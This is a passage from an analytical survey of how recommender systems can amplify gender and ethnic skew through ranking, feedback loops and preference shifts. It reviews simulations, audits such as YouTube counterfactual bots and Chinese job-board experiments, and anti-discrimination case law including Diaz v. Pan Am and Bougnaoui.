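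Feeds such as Twitter's rank posts by combining predictions of several kinds of behaviour, and people give some of these behaviours more thought than others. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about seven platforms, including TikTok and Amazon, and found that the care people reported taking varied considerably between actions, even on the same platform. The weight given to each prediction therefore affects how much hasty behaviour influences the ranking. The researchers propose correcting the ranking by using these differences in care or small surveys of what users want.

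### Whose judgment is the real one?

All these studies treat some of a person's judgments as closer than others to what that person really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues favour the reflective self's preferences, but acknowledge that a person could be said to have two inconsistent sets of preferences. Agan and colleagues call slow decisions "preferences" for convenience, but accept that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

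Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the problem affects the whole field. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as a system that estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. This description justifies recommenders by their benefits to users, on the theory that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that most research relies on outdated economic theories contradicted by decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy.

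If they are right, a platform can't defend a skewed list just by saying it satisfies users' preferences, because it hasn't shown that what it learned from clicks is related to their welfare. But the same objection applies to a critic who says the list goes against users' true preferences. The critic also needs a reason to trust one judgment over another, and having had longer to think is not always a good reason. A recruiter with plenty of time may talk himself into a theory about who would fit in, and reach a more prejudiced judgment than his first impression.

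Meta-preferences offer a partial answer because they let users decide which of their own tendencies should count. A system that learns a recruiter's habit of favouring men works against her own wishes if she regrets the habit and wants to stop. But if she has never thought about it, she may have no considered preference for the system to misread, at least until someone asks her.

What users want is easier to establish in recruiting than in dating, because a recruiter chooses on behalf of an employer, who may have a written policy of equal treatment. Such a policy states a preference directly, so it doesn't have to be inferred from clicks, and the people who wrote it usually had time to think. But some companies write these policies mainly for others to read, so a policy may not reflect what the employer wants.

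## Skew that the system adds beyond what users choose

Even if recruiters' clicks match what they want, the lists they receive can be far more skewed than the clicks. This excess is the system-added skew, C − E in the earlier accounting. The Institute based its Breeze opinion on this distinction, accepting that users have ethnic preferences but saying the app may not amplify them. System-added skew can arise in a single ranking, and it can grow when a system learns from responses to its own lists.

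### A small difference at the top of a list

Suppose users click on 10% of the items they see from group A and 9% of those from group B. The groups are the same size, and the model predicts these rates correctly, with no differences between items within a group. A top-ten list then contains only items from A, as in the earlier example of men and women on a recruiting site. If both groups were shown equally, B would receive 9 of every 19 clicks, or 47.4%. The system reduces that share to zero, which adds 47.4 points of skew.

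The platform gains little from filling the screen with A items. Ten A items average 1 click per screen, and five of each would average 0.95. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) argues more generally that even a perfectly accurate predictor doesn't guarantee fair exposure, because ranking concentrates attention at the top.

Predictions usually vary within groups too, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose predicted click rates follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 10% for A and 9% for B and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the platform shows the best half of all items, B gets about 40% of the places. If it shows only the best 1%, B gets about 20%. The groups overlap heavily in the middle of the curve, but A has many more items at the high end, so B's share falls as the list gets shorter.

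### Being shown and being liked

A platform could avoid the sharp cut-off by dividing exposure in proportion to the clicks each group received in the previous round. This sounds fair, but it goes wrong slowly. Suppose each group starts with 500 views. A gets 50 clicks and B gets 45, so B receives 47.4% of the next round's exposure. In that round B has fewer views *and* a lower click rate, so its share of clicks falls to 44.8%. Each round multiplies the odds of showing B by 0.9:

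B's odds after n rounds = B's starting odds × 0.9ⁿ

The table compares this rule with one that divides exposure in proportion to click rates, meaning clicks divided by views.

| Rounds | B's share, by click counts | B's share, by click rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 47.4% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 47.4% |

Users' tastes are the same in both columns. The first rule uses click counts, and a click count is the number of views multiplied by the click rate, so it reflects how often an item is shown as well as how much users like it. B is slightly less popular, so the system shows it less. B then gets fewer clicks because it is shown less, and the rule counts the drop as new evidence that B is unpopular.

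Counting clicks can also preserve a skew that arose by chance. If users like both groups equally but B starts with 20% of the exposure, B will get 20% of the clicks and stay at 20% indefinitely. Dividing clicks by views would bring B to 50% after one round. This could apply to Burke's recruiter if men topped the first list by chance.

Click rates are still unreliable when the platform has little data. Suppose users prefer B, clicking on it 11% of the time and on A 10% of the time, and the platform shows each one 100 times. B will get fewer clicks than A in more than a third of these tests. If the platform then shows only A, it will collect no more data on B and won't discover the mistake.

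### Simulations of the loop

Real recommenders personalise their lists, so their feedback loops are harder to work out by hand. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one item based on its apparent value and its position in the list. An item in tenth place had to seem more than six times as valuable as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

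The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that knew how much each user would value every item. They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the overlap under the ideal recommender served as the baseline.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained them every round on the latest choices, the overlap exceeded the ideal level for all four recommenders and kept rising, but users received no matching gain in value. Users who got less value tended to be the ones whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

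Because tastes were fixed, the extra similarity must have come from the recommenders. The simulation had no demographic groups, but Chaney and colleagues suggest that users with unusual tastes may lose most. This would disadvantage a sex or an ethnic group only if its members' tastes differed from the majority's. Matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from patterns of behaviour, made users about as similar as a method that matched items' attributes to users' profiles, but it spread consumption less evenly across items.

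Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, compared men and women. They started with about a million real film ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women, then simulated 20 rounds in which users accepted some of the recommended films and the system added those films to their profiles. Of the three algorithms they tested, one recommended the most popular films, one recommended films that similar users had rated, and one learned to rank films in pairs.

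With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round. The mix of genres in women's profiles moved closer to the mix that all users had started with, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also moved further from their own starting points than men's did.

This is partly because men supplied about 75% of the ratings, which weighted the overall mix three to one towards men's. Women's typical mix therefore started about three times as far from the overall mix as men's did, so a pull towards the overall mix would move women's further.

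The simulated users chose films by their position on the list, regardless of taste. Real women could skip films at the top that they disliked, so the simulation probably overstates the drift. Mansoury and colleagues make clear that the system's record of users' tastes changed, not the tastes themselves. But the next model learns from that record, so women could receive worse recommendations even if their tastes stayed the same. This would harm women as viewers. The study doesn't measure whether films by women lost exposure.

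The paper also includes a mathematical argument that popularity bias must grow, but it assumes that in every round the recommended films are more popular than those already in the data. Given that assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The simulation is better evidence because the algorithms could have behaved differently.

### Honest mistakes that favour the majority

Uncertainty about what each user likes can disadvantage a minority even without a feedback loop. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models a platform whose objective is to give all its users what they prefer, but which has only an imperfect signal of their tastes.

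Suppose that 20 out of 100 users prefer minority content, and that a platform's signal of each user's taste is right 75% of the time for both groups. The signal will mark 35 users as preferring minority content, 15 correctly and 20 wrongly. Since most of the marked users belong to the majority, the platform pleases the most people by giving all 100 users majority content. The error rate is the same for both groups and the platform is trying to please users, but minority users don't get the content they prefer, and its creators get no exposure.

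Better data can reverse the result. If the signal is right 90% of the time, it marks 26 of 100 users as minority, 18 of them correctly. The platform gives all 26 minority content, which is more than the minority's 20% share of users. This example contradicts Haupt's claim that symmetric errors can never push minority content above that share. The claim does hold for the paper's main example, in which the errors follow the same bell curve for both groups. Haupt shows that with other kinds of error, minority content can get anything from nothing to twice the minority's share.

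Prediction errors can also reinforce themselves. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how users whose tastes a model predicts poorly receive less relevant recommendations and engage less. If the platform trains its model on engagement data, it then has less data on the users whose tastes the model already predicts least accurately.

### Women writers in book recommendations

Results from real data are less uniform. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, used records from Amazon, Goodreads and BookCrossing. From each source they sampled 1,000 readers who had rated or shelved at least five books by authors of known gender. They generated 50 recommendations for each reader with several standard algorithms, then compared the share of women among the recommended authors with the share among the authors the reader had already rated or shelved.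 The figures here come from the preprint, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in 2021.

The table shows the average share of women among authors of known gender. For these results, the algorithms used data on which books people had rated or shelved but ignored the scores. The item-based method recommends books that share readers with the books a person already has, and the user-based method recommends books that similar readers chose.

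| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' own books | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Most popular books | 48.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 39.8% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| Learning to rank pairs | 38.3% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| Item-based | 36.5% | 45.4% | 49.1% |
| User-based | 40.1% | 39.3% | 42.2% |

The item-based method lowered women's share by about 3 points on Amazon and raised it by about 4 points on the other two sites. Most other personalised results were within 2 points of women's share of the readers' own books. A list of bestsellers favoured women on Amazon and slightly disadvantaged them elsewhere. These results don't seem to show that recommenders generally amplify a preference for men.

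The gaps were sometimes larger when the algorithms learned from the scores readers gave. On Goodreads, 36.4% of the user-based method's recommendations were books by women, compared with 45.3% of the books readers had rated. On BookCrossing, only 28.6% of matrix factorisation's recommendations were books by women, but the method barely worked as a recommender there. It filled 50,000 recommendation slots with 69 different books, so the gender balance of those books determined almost everyone's list.

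Averages can also hide differences between individual readers. The methods in the table generally recommended more books by women to readers who had chosen more of them. The methods that learned from scores responded less to the balance in a reader's own choices, and readers whose books were evenly split between men and women tended to get lists with more books by men than by women.

These results depend on incomplete data, since the researchers could establish the author's gender for only about 35% of the Goodreads books and 29% of the Amazon books. Amazon and Goodreads also recommend books themselves, so the readers' histories used as the baseline may already include some skew from earlier recommendations. And because the study generated one set of lists without feeding responses back into the system, it can't show whether a gap of 3 points would grow, shrink or stay the same after years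 of retraining.

Whether a list looks skewed also depends on the baseline. Women wrote 22.7% of the books with known author gender in the Library of Congress data. A list with 40% of its books by women is above that share, about equal to the share in Amazon readers' own books, and below a target of 50%. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to say which baseline is correct.

### When the loop changes what users want

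In the cases so far, users' tastes stayed fixed while the system's lists or records drifted, but people can come to like what they see often. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a user whose interest in an item changes each time the item appears. For the items that reinforce interest most strongly, a click raises the user's interest by 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount.

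At an interest level of zero, the user is equally likely to click or not, so interest doesn't tend to rise or fall. At 0.5, the chance of a click is 62%, and interest rises by about 0.0024 per appearance on average. At −0.5, it falls at the same rate. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to become strong.

The researchers ran the model for 5,000 steps, with 100 items and five recommendations at a time, and measured how far the user's interests moved from their starting point. Interests moved faster under a recommender that had exact data on the user's current interests than under two algorithms that had to learn them by trying items out. They moved most slowly under random recommendations. With every system except the random one, both the lists and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

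More accurate prediction made the problem worse here, because the system kept showing users the items they were most likely to click, and clicking made them like those items even more. Comparing its predictions with the clicks would not have revealed anything wrong. The problem worsened fastest under a system that ignored current interest and chose the items whose appeal was growing most quickly. This strategy also maximised clicks in the long run.

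The items in this model can stand for whole categories. If two of them were men's and women's profiles, a recruiter with a slight initial preference for men might end up with a strong one. This is an extrapolation, because the simulation used invented data and a single user. The extrapolation also assumes that interest reinforces itself. Jiang and colleagues show that interest can stabilise under other assumptions, for example if it tends to return to a resting point. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent, whereas recommenders commonly use one person's behaviour to choose items for another.

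If preferences do change in this way, "beyond what users want" no longer has a single meaning. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) cites arguments by Carroll and colleagues and by Ashton and Franklin that recommendations which shift users' preferences can count as manipulation. Identifying such a shift requires knowing what the preferences were before it.

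### Initial, current or counterfactual preferences

Chee and colleagues separate a user's inherent preferences, which stay fixed, from a current profile that also depends on what the user has recently chosen. A simpler rule with invented numbers shows why this distinction matters. Suppose that recruiters would initially give women 45% of their attention, and that their preference then adjusts to the lists they see:

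current preference = 0.6 × initial preference + 0.4 × women's share of recent lists

Suppose also that the share of women in the system's lists is always 12 percentage points below the share recruiters currently want. The process settles when recruiters want 37% women and the lists contain 25%. The table compares that 25% with four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Women's share under the baseline | System-added skew |
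|---|---|---|
| Initial preference | 45% | 20 points |
| Current preference | 37% | 12 points |
| Preference after lists with 50% women | 47% | 22 points |
| Preference after lists with 40% women | 43% | 18 points |

Recruiters' current preference is the easiest baseline to measure, and using it respects what they want today. But it also means treating the 8 points by which the platform has shifted that preference as the recruiters' own choice. A platform that shifts its users' preferences more therefore appears to add less skew.

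The initial preference avoids this problem if someone recorded it before the platform had any influence. But people's preferences also change for good reasons. A reader who had never tried women novelists may discover several through recommendations and come to choose them half the time. A list that matched her new taste perfectly would look skewed towards women when measured against her initial preference. Schools, bookshops and other websites may also have biased that initial preference over the years.

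A *counterfactual preference* is what the same people would want now if they had spent the same period with a different system. This baseline allows for ordinary changes of mind and holds the platform responsible only for the difference it made. It is the best of the three for assigning responsibility, but someone has to choose the alternative system. As the table shows, lists that are half women and lists that match an applicant pool that is 40% women lead to different results, and neither choice is uniquely neutral. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, even random lists gradually change what the user likes.

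Some of these alternatives may also be impossible to sustain. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a platform that offers menus to a user whose preferences depend on past choices. Its benchmark is the most rewarding mix of items that a user with a perfectly even history would choose. The paper proves that no method can guarantee the platform nearly as much reward in the long run, even if it knows exactly how the user's preferences will respond. Choosing that mix changes the user's history, and the user may then no longer choose the same things. The benchmark measures the platform's reward rather than fairness, but a counterfactual baseline faces a similar difficulty. What people would choose on their first day with balanced lists may be a poor guide to what they would choose after a year of them.

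The platform can't start a recruiter over from her first day with a different system, so any estimate has to come from comparing groups of people who used different systems. It could also ask her whether she approves of how her preferences have changed, which would be asking about what Ashton and Franklin call meta-preferences. Her approval would matter somewhat, particularly if she could say what she had learned, but the lists may have influenced that judgment too.

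## How to tell the explanations apart

A list of mostly male candidates could come from recruiters who prefer men, from recruiters who click in haste, or from a system that learned from its own earlier lists. The platform's log may not be enough to tell these explanations apart, because it records only how people responded to what the platform showed them, and different causes can produce the same data.

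### Two histories, one log

Suppose a recruiting site's log covers 2,000 views of equally qualified candidates. Men appeared in the top half of the list 1,000 times and got 100 clicks. Women appeared in the bottom half 1,000 times and got 50.

In one scenario, recruiters prefer men. They click on 10% of the men and 5% of the women wherever they appear in the list, and the system learned this and put the men first. In another, recruiters have no preference between men and women, but they tire as they scroll, so they click on 10% of the profiles in the top half and 5% of those in the bottom half. Men happened to be at the top of the first list, and the system has kept them there because it ranks by clicks.

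More data of the same kind would not help, but swapping the two halves of the list would.

| History | Click rates in the log | Click rates after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters prefer men | Men 10%, women 5% | Men 10%, women 5% |
| Recruiters tire as they scroll | Men 10%, women 5% | Men 5%, women 10% |
| Recruiters favour men only in haste | Men 10%, women 5% | Men 10%, women 5% |

The swap identifies the loop, but it can't distinguish a preference that recruiters would stand by from a habit they would regret.

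*Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) expresses the problem as

Y = O × R

In the equation Y = O × R, O is 1 if the platform showed the item to the user, R is 1 if the user truly prefers it, and Y is 1 if the log records a click. If the platform didn't show the item, the log records no click, whatever the user prefers. The equation also assumes that users who see an item click on it exactly when they prefer it. But people may click in haste, so even a method that perfectly recovers R from the equation may recover only their clicking habits.

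Logs can also make a recommender seem more influential than it is. Someone looking at winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. For this reason, *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) argues that estimates that attribute 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders are probably too high. Similarly, a recruiter who clicks on a recommended man might have found him through a search.

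### The available tests

Each of these tests holds something fixed that an ordinary log lets vary.

| Test | What it holds fixed | What the explanations predict | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exposure for a fraction of traffic | Each item's chance of appearing, and its position | Held preference or haste: the gap in click rates remains. System-added skew: the gap shrinks | Whether users would stand by their clicks |
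| Rank against stated preference, item by item | The user's rating of each item | Held preference: equal ratings get equal ranks. Haste or system-added skew: one group ranks higher | Which of the two caused the gap, or whether the ratings are honest |
| Simulated users who follow or ignore recommendations | The history up to the point where they diverge | System-added skew: followers see a more skewed selection than the real user chose. Users' choices: they don't | Why the real user chose as they did |
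| Paired profiles that differ in one trait | The rest of the profile, and the rule for responding | Direct use of the trait: the lists differ at once. Feedback loop: the difference grows | Where the system learned to use the trait |
| Content that only the algorithm can perceive | What users see | Reactions to this item: no gap. Classification by software: a gap | Where the software learned the association |
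| Prices and auction outcomes | The ad, the bid and the target audience | Competition: the gap follows prices. Predicted responses: it follows click rates | What the platform's designers wanted |
| Design documents | What the designer knew at the time | Unencoded value: a written aim has no term in the objective. Indifference: no such aim | Whether the aim was sincere, or what caused the skew |

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users, has tried random exposure on a live feed. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the app sometimes replaced one video in a recommended list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without users knowing. In about two weeks, the researchers recorded 1,186,059 showings of random videos to 27,285 people, each of whom saw at least ten.

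A recruiting site with enough traffic could use the same procedure to compare click rates for men and women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 10% and 9% at the 5% significance level, it would need about 13,500 random views of each group. If it randomised one place in a hundred, that would take 2.7 million views in total.

Showing people items at random doesn't remove the influence of what they were shown before. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) points out that the viewing histories in Kuaishou's data still come from the ordinary recommended feed. It also describes a more controlled experiment by the website Upworthy, which kept an article and its picture the same and assigned headlines at random, so any consistent difference in clicks came from the wording.

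Comparing rank with stated preference, as the Facebook ranking audit did, can reveal a mismatch that click data alone would not show. But the comparison depends on when users stated their preferences. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, compares the preferences in users' profiles with the articles recommended to them and the ones they clicked on. The researchers had only a current snapshot of each profile, so they couldn't tell whether users had revised their preferences after seeing the recommendations.

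The Facebook studies that used invisible images and auction prices are examples of two of the other tests.

Design documents may be most revealing when they record a decision against a fairness measure. Suppose a company tested a rule for equal exposure and dropped it because recruiters sent 1% fewer messages. The company left out equal exposure because it valued those messages more, not because it overlooked fairness.

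### Bots that take over from real users

Audits of YouTube found that blindly following its recommendations led to ideologically biased political videos, but records of real people's viewing showed no rise in radical content over time or during long sessions. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither kind of evidence could establish the cause, because viewing records don't show what YouTube recommended and audits don't show what the same person would have watched without recommendations.

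The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, 32 from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One chose the first video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the homepage.

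The researchers define the user's preference by subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommendation-following bot's videos

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users under all three rules, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommendations pushed people towards extremes. In the researchers' regressions, which controlled for what people had watched before, the baseline gap ranged from 0.016 for random sidebar choices to 0.047 for the homepage, on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos, so the recommendations had the strongest moderating effect on the heaviest far-right viewers. The gap didn't change over the 60 videos, which is evidence against a rapid spiral in either direction.

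In a second experiment, which is more relevant to feedback loops, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist viewer. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a small share remained on the homepage after 90. A similar test on a recruiting site could measure how long candidate lists stay skewed after a recruiter starts responding equally to men and women.

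These results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded. A more basic problem is that the real users were also shown recommendations while they built up their histories. This design counts everything they watched towards their preference, even videos they clicked on hastily or had come to like partly because of earlier recommendations.

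### Why audits and viewing records disagree

An earlier simulation, *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023), offers an explanation for the conflicting evidence. It models 600 users with political views from left to right, and 600 items in five topics from Far Left to Far Right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much that user values it. Centrist items appeal to many users, and the most extreme items to only a few. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar records and suggests 20 new items based on what they consumed.

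In the first simulation, users choose at random from the recommender's suggestions, much as some audit bots do. Wherever they start, the recommender shows them more and more far-left and far-right items. For users who start with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps.

In the second simulation, users are more likely to choose items that have more utility for them. The researchers compare their choices with a topic's *relative utility*:

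relative utility = utility of the topic's items to the user ÷ utility of all items to the user

A recommender amplifies a topic when the topic makes up more of what a user consumes than it would if the user could choose from the whole catalogue. For example, if the user would choose the topic 25% of the time but it makes up 50% of what they consume, the recommender has amplified it. By this measure, the recommender studied didn't amplify the extreme topics, and on average users consumed less of them than they would have without it.

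The same recommender can therefore seem to promote extreme content when a bot chooses at random and reduce it when users have tastes of their own. The researchers call their model something like an "existence proof", because it shows that one reasonable set of assumptions can reconcile the evidence. They didn't test many others, and users' tastes in the model never changed. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) provides some support from real data. In two datasets, personalised methods amplified items with content warnings less than lists of popular or random items did, although the study compared recommendations rather than what people did with them.

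Results from simulated users can also depend on small choices by the researcher. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) tried to replicate the finding by Chaney and colleagues that recommenders make users' choices too similar. Changing one line of code, so that users were paired by their true preferences, led to a very different conclusion. When researchers measure the outcome can matter as much. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users who relied more on recommendations could appear to have more varied consumption at the end of a simulation. But over time, each user's consumption became less varied, however much they relied on recommendations.

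### From partisan videos to discrimination

Researchers could apply the YouTube study's design to recruiting. One bot could repeat a recruiter's real clicks while others click on whatever the site ranks highest, and researchers could compare the share of women in the lists the bots are shown. They would also have to record where candidates appear, because the harm falls on the candidates, and a woman ranked fiftieth loses out if the recruiter never scrolls far enough to see her.

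The political findings themselves don't apply here, because showing people less extreme content than they would choose may do some good, while showing them fewer women than they would choose adds the kind of skew critics complain about. But the effect in the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues comes from a topic's small audience, not its politics, and they say that harmless niche content, such as videos about Japanese carpentry, might be affected the same way. Music by a small minority could therefore lose exposure even among people who want to hear it.

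A newer study, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), tests how a platform responds to the person receiving its recommendations. Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. A language model controlled each account and reacted to posts according to one of 14 fixed personas. Accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location they displayed to X.

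When the researchers pooled the personas, changing one of these traits mostly made no detectable difference to the content X showed, such as its toxicity or political slant. Within individual personas, they found about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, and the direction varied, so X may respond to these traits differently for different users. But about half of the significant effects could be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence about any particular persona. It also didn't measure whether users' own posts reached fewer readers.

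### Identical profiles for men and women

The job-platform experiment that Kuhn described applies a similar method to employment. Zhang and Kuhn (2025) report in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* that the experiment used 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards. The profiles were in pairs that listed the same kind of desired job in the same city and were identical except for gender and a name to match it.

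The researchers used timing to separate the possible causes. They collected the first recommendations as soon as they published a pair of profiles, before either profile had any activity or any recruiter had reacted. A systematic gap at this stage had to come from the boards' use of gender. Two weeks later, recruiters' reactions could also have influenced the lists. The researchers then used each profile to apply to its top ten jobs and refreshed the page to see what changed. They repeated the procedure twice more, two weeks apart.

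The gaps look very different depending on which jobs the comparison includes.

| Difference between men's and women's jobs | Jobs only one of the pair saw | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay in men's jobs | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra experience requested in men's jobs | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| More stereotypically female wording in women's jobs | 0.58 standard deviations | 0.07 standard deviations |

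The gaps in the last column are small because 87.6% of the jobs shown to a pair were the same for both members. Among the jobs that only one member saw, those recommended to women were more likely to call for patience and carefulness or to mention appearance.

Among these unshared jobs, most of the gaps were already present in the first recommendations, although the pay gap was not yet statistically significant. Zhang and Kuhn therefore attribute the gaps mainly to the boards' matching software. But later behavior by workers and recruiters may have contributed more to the gap in stereotypically female wording than this suggests. The share of jobs that differed within a pair rose from 9.7% to 17.6% during the experiment, and the wording gap across all recommended jobs rose from just over 0.04 standard deviations to more than 0.10. The wording gap also tended to be larger after recruiters had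 viewed a pair's profiles more often, which suggests that recruiters' reactions contributed to it. However, the profiles always applied to the jobs at the top of the list, whereas women who ignored stereotypical recommendations might have led the boards to make fewer of them.

The fictitious workers' behavior can't have affected the first recommendations, but other people's earlier behavior may have. The boards could have trained their matching software on years of real applications and recruiters' responses, though the experiment can't show whether they did. If women apply more often for jobs with flexible hours, the boards may have learned a real pattern and applied it to every woman.

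An audit of recommendations also covers only part of the hiring process. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, separates bias in the algorithm from bias in two later decisions. Job seekers may rule themselves out by not applying, and recruiters may treat applications unfairly. Data on who gets hired would combine all three biases.

### Which preference counts as the user's own?

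Suppose an auditor runs every available test on a recruiting site whose lists contain 35% women. Recruiters give women 40% of their clicks under random exposure and 44% when they have plenty of time. New recruiters who have never seen the site's lists give women 46%, and in a confidential survey, recruiters say they want 50%. All four figures could be accurate. Women's share of the lists is 5 to 15 percentage points too low, depending on which figure the auditor uses. A larger sample would make each figure more precise, but it wouldn't show which one represents what recruiters really want. Choosing among them, like choosing between initial and current preferences, requires a judgment about which influences a person should have to accept as their own.

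Studies usually settle this question by definition. Hosseinmardi and colleagues subtract the effect of recommendations and count whatever remains as preference, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assign tastes to their simulated users in advance.

On the job boards, it isn't clear whether the system is supposed to have learned the applicant's own preferences or those typical of her gender. Zhang and Kuhn point out that their profiles included nothing about flexible hours or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess what each applicant wanted. Such a guess helps women with typical preferences find suitable jobs sooner, but makes the search harder for other women. A board could learn most women's preferences correctly and still give a woman who would happily travel for work reason to complain that it was wrong about her.

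## Whether user behaviour excuses the platform in law

When a job board hides a vacancy from a woman who would have wanted it, the company can reply that its software only learned what people click on. American courts dealt with a similar defence long before recommenders existed, when employers said they were only hiring the staff their customers preferred.

### Pan Am's passengers

In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to Pan American World Airways for a job as a cabin attendant. Pan Am turned him down because it hired only women for that work. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. It allows an employer to require a particular sex only where sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning one reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business.

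Pan Am presented a survey showing that passengers preferred stewardesses, and a psychiatrist testified for the airline that women were better at calming people in a sealed cabin. The trial court accepted this evidence and ruled for Pan Am.

The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), without disputing what passengers liked. The judges held that sex is a necessary qualification only if hiring both sexes would undermine the essence of the business, in this case carrying passengers safely. They thought it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' preferences and prejudices decide whether sex discrimination was valid, since Congress had passed the law largely to overcome such prejudices. An employer could rely on customers' preferences only if it could not otherwise perform its primary function.

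A click log may be better evidence of what customers want than Pan Am's survey was, but the airline would have lost even with better evidence. Customer preference is an even weaker defence for racial discrimination, because the exception for occupational qualifications doesn't cover race. In 2010 another appeals court ruled against an Indiana nursing home that had honoured a resident's wish not to have Black aides.

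European law is similar. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a French consultancy had dismissed an engineer after a client objected to her headscarf. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that such wishes from a client could not count as a genuine occupational requirement. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives an example of a lawful restriction, a women's clothing brand that recruits only women to model its clothes, where the reason for the restriction is the work itself.

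### Does the rule reach platforms?

Title VII binds employers with 15 or more employees, along with employment agencies and unions. If Burke's recruiter works for an American company of that size, the company can't defend a preference for men by saying that its clients share it. It is less clear whether the site that ranked the candidates is also liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, was not an employment agency on the facts alleged, but could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. The applicants claimed that employers had delegated part of the job of rejecting people to the software.

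Showing someone a job advertisement is a step further from hiring them. In a 2022 letter, *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, lawyers at Gupta Wessler acting for a truckers' organisation asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to investigate gender and age discrimination in Facebook's job advertising.

General business laws can apply even where employment law doesn't. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a 48-year-old woman sue under the state's law against discrimination by businesses. She alleged that Facebook had kept life-insurance advertisements from women and older people. The court did not decide whether that was true. The Dutch opinion on Breeze relied on a comparable duty on businesses not to discriminate in their services, and the same Institute later applied that duty to Facebook.

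### Global Witness's advertisements

Global Witness, a campaigning organisation, supplied the evidence for complaints against Meta in the Netherlands and France. It paid Facebook to show advertisements, with gender-neutral wording and pictures, that linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed. NL Times' *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* reports that Global Witness used nine advertisements in the Dutch test and asked Facebook to show them to residents aged 18 or older.

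Global Witness ran tests in the Netherlands, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, men made up 91% of the audience for the mechanic advertisements, and women 79% of the audience for the preschool-teacher ones.

A shortage of women on Facebook could not explain both results, because the skews ran in opposite directions. But the figures alone don't show whether Facebook had learned from clicks, classified the jobs by their content, or favoured whichever audience was cheaper to reach. They also don't show how many men and women in the target audience were qualified or interested. Imana and colleagues had controlled for qualifications in their American audit by pairing similar jobs. Global Witness's tests were weaker evidence of what caused the skews, but the complainants did not need to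 prove a cause at the start of the case.

### The Dutch opinion

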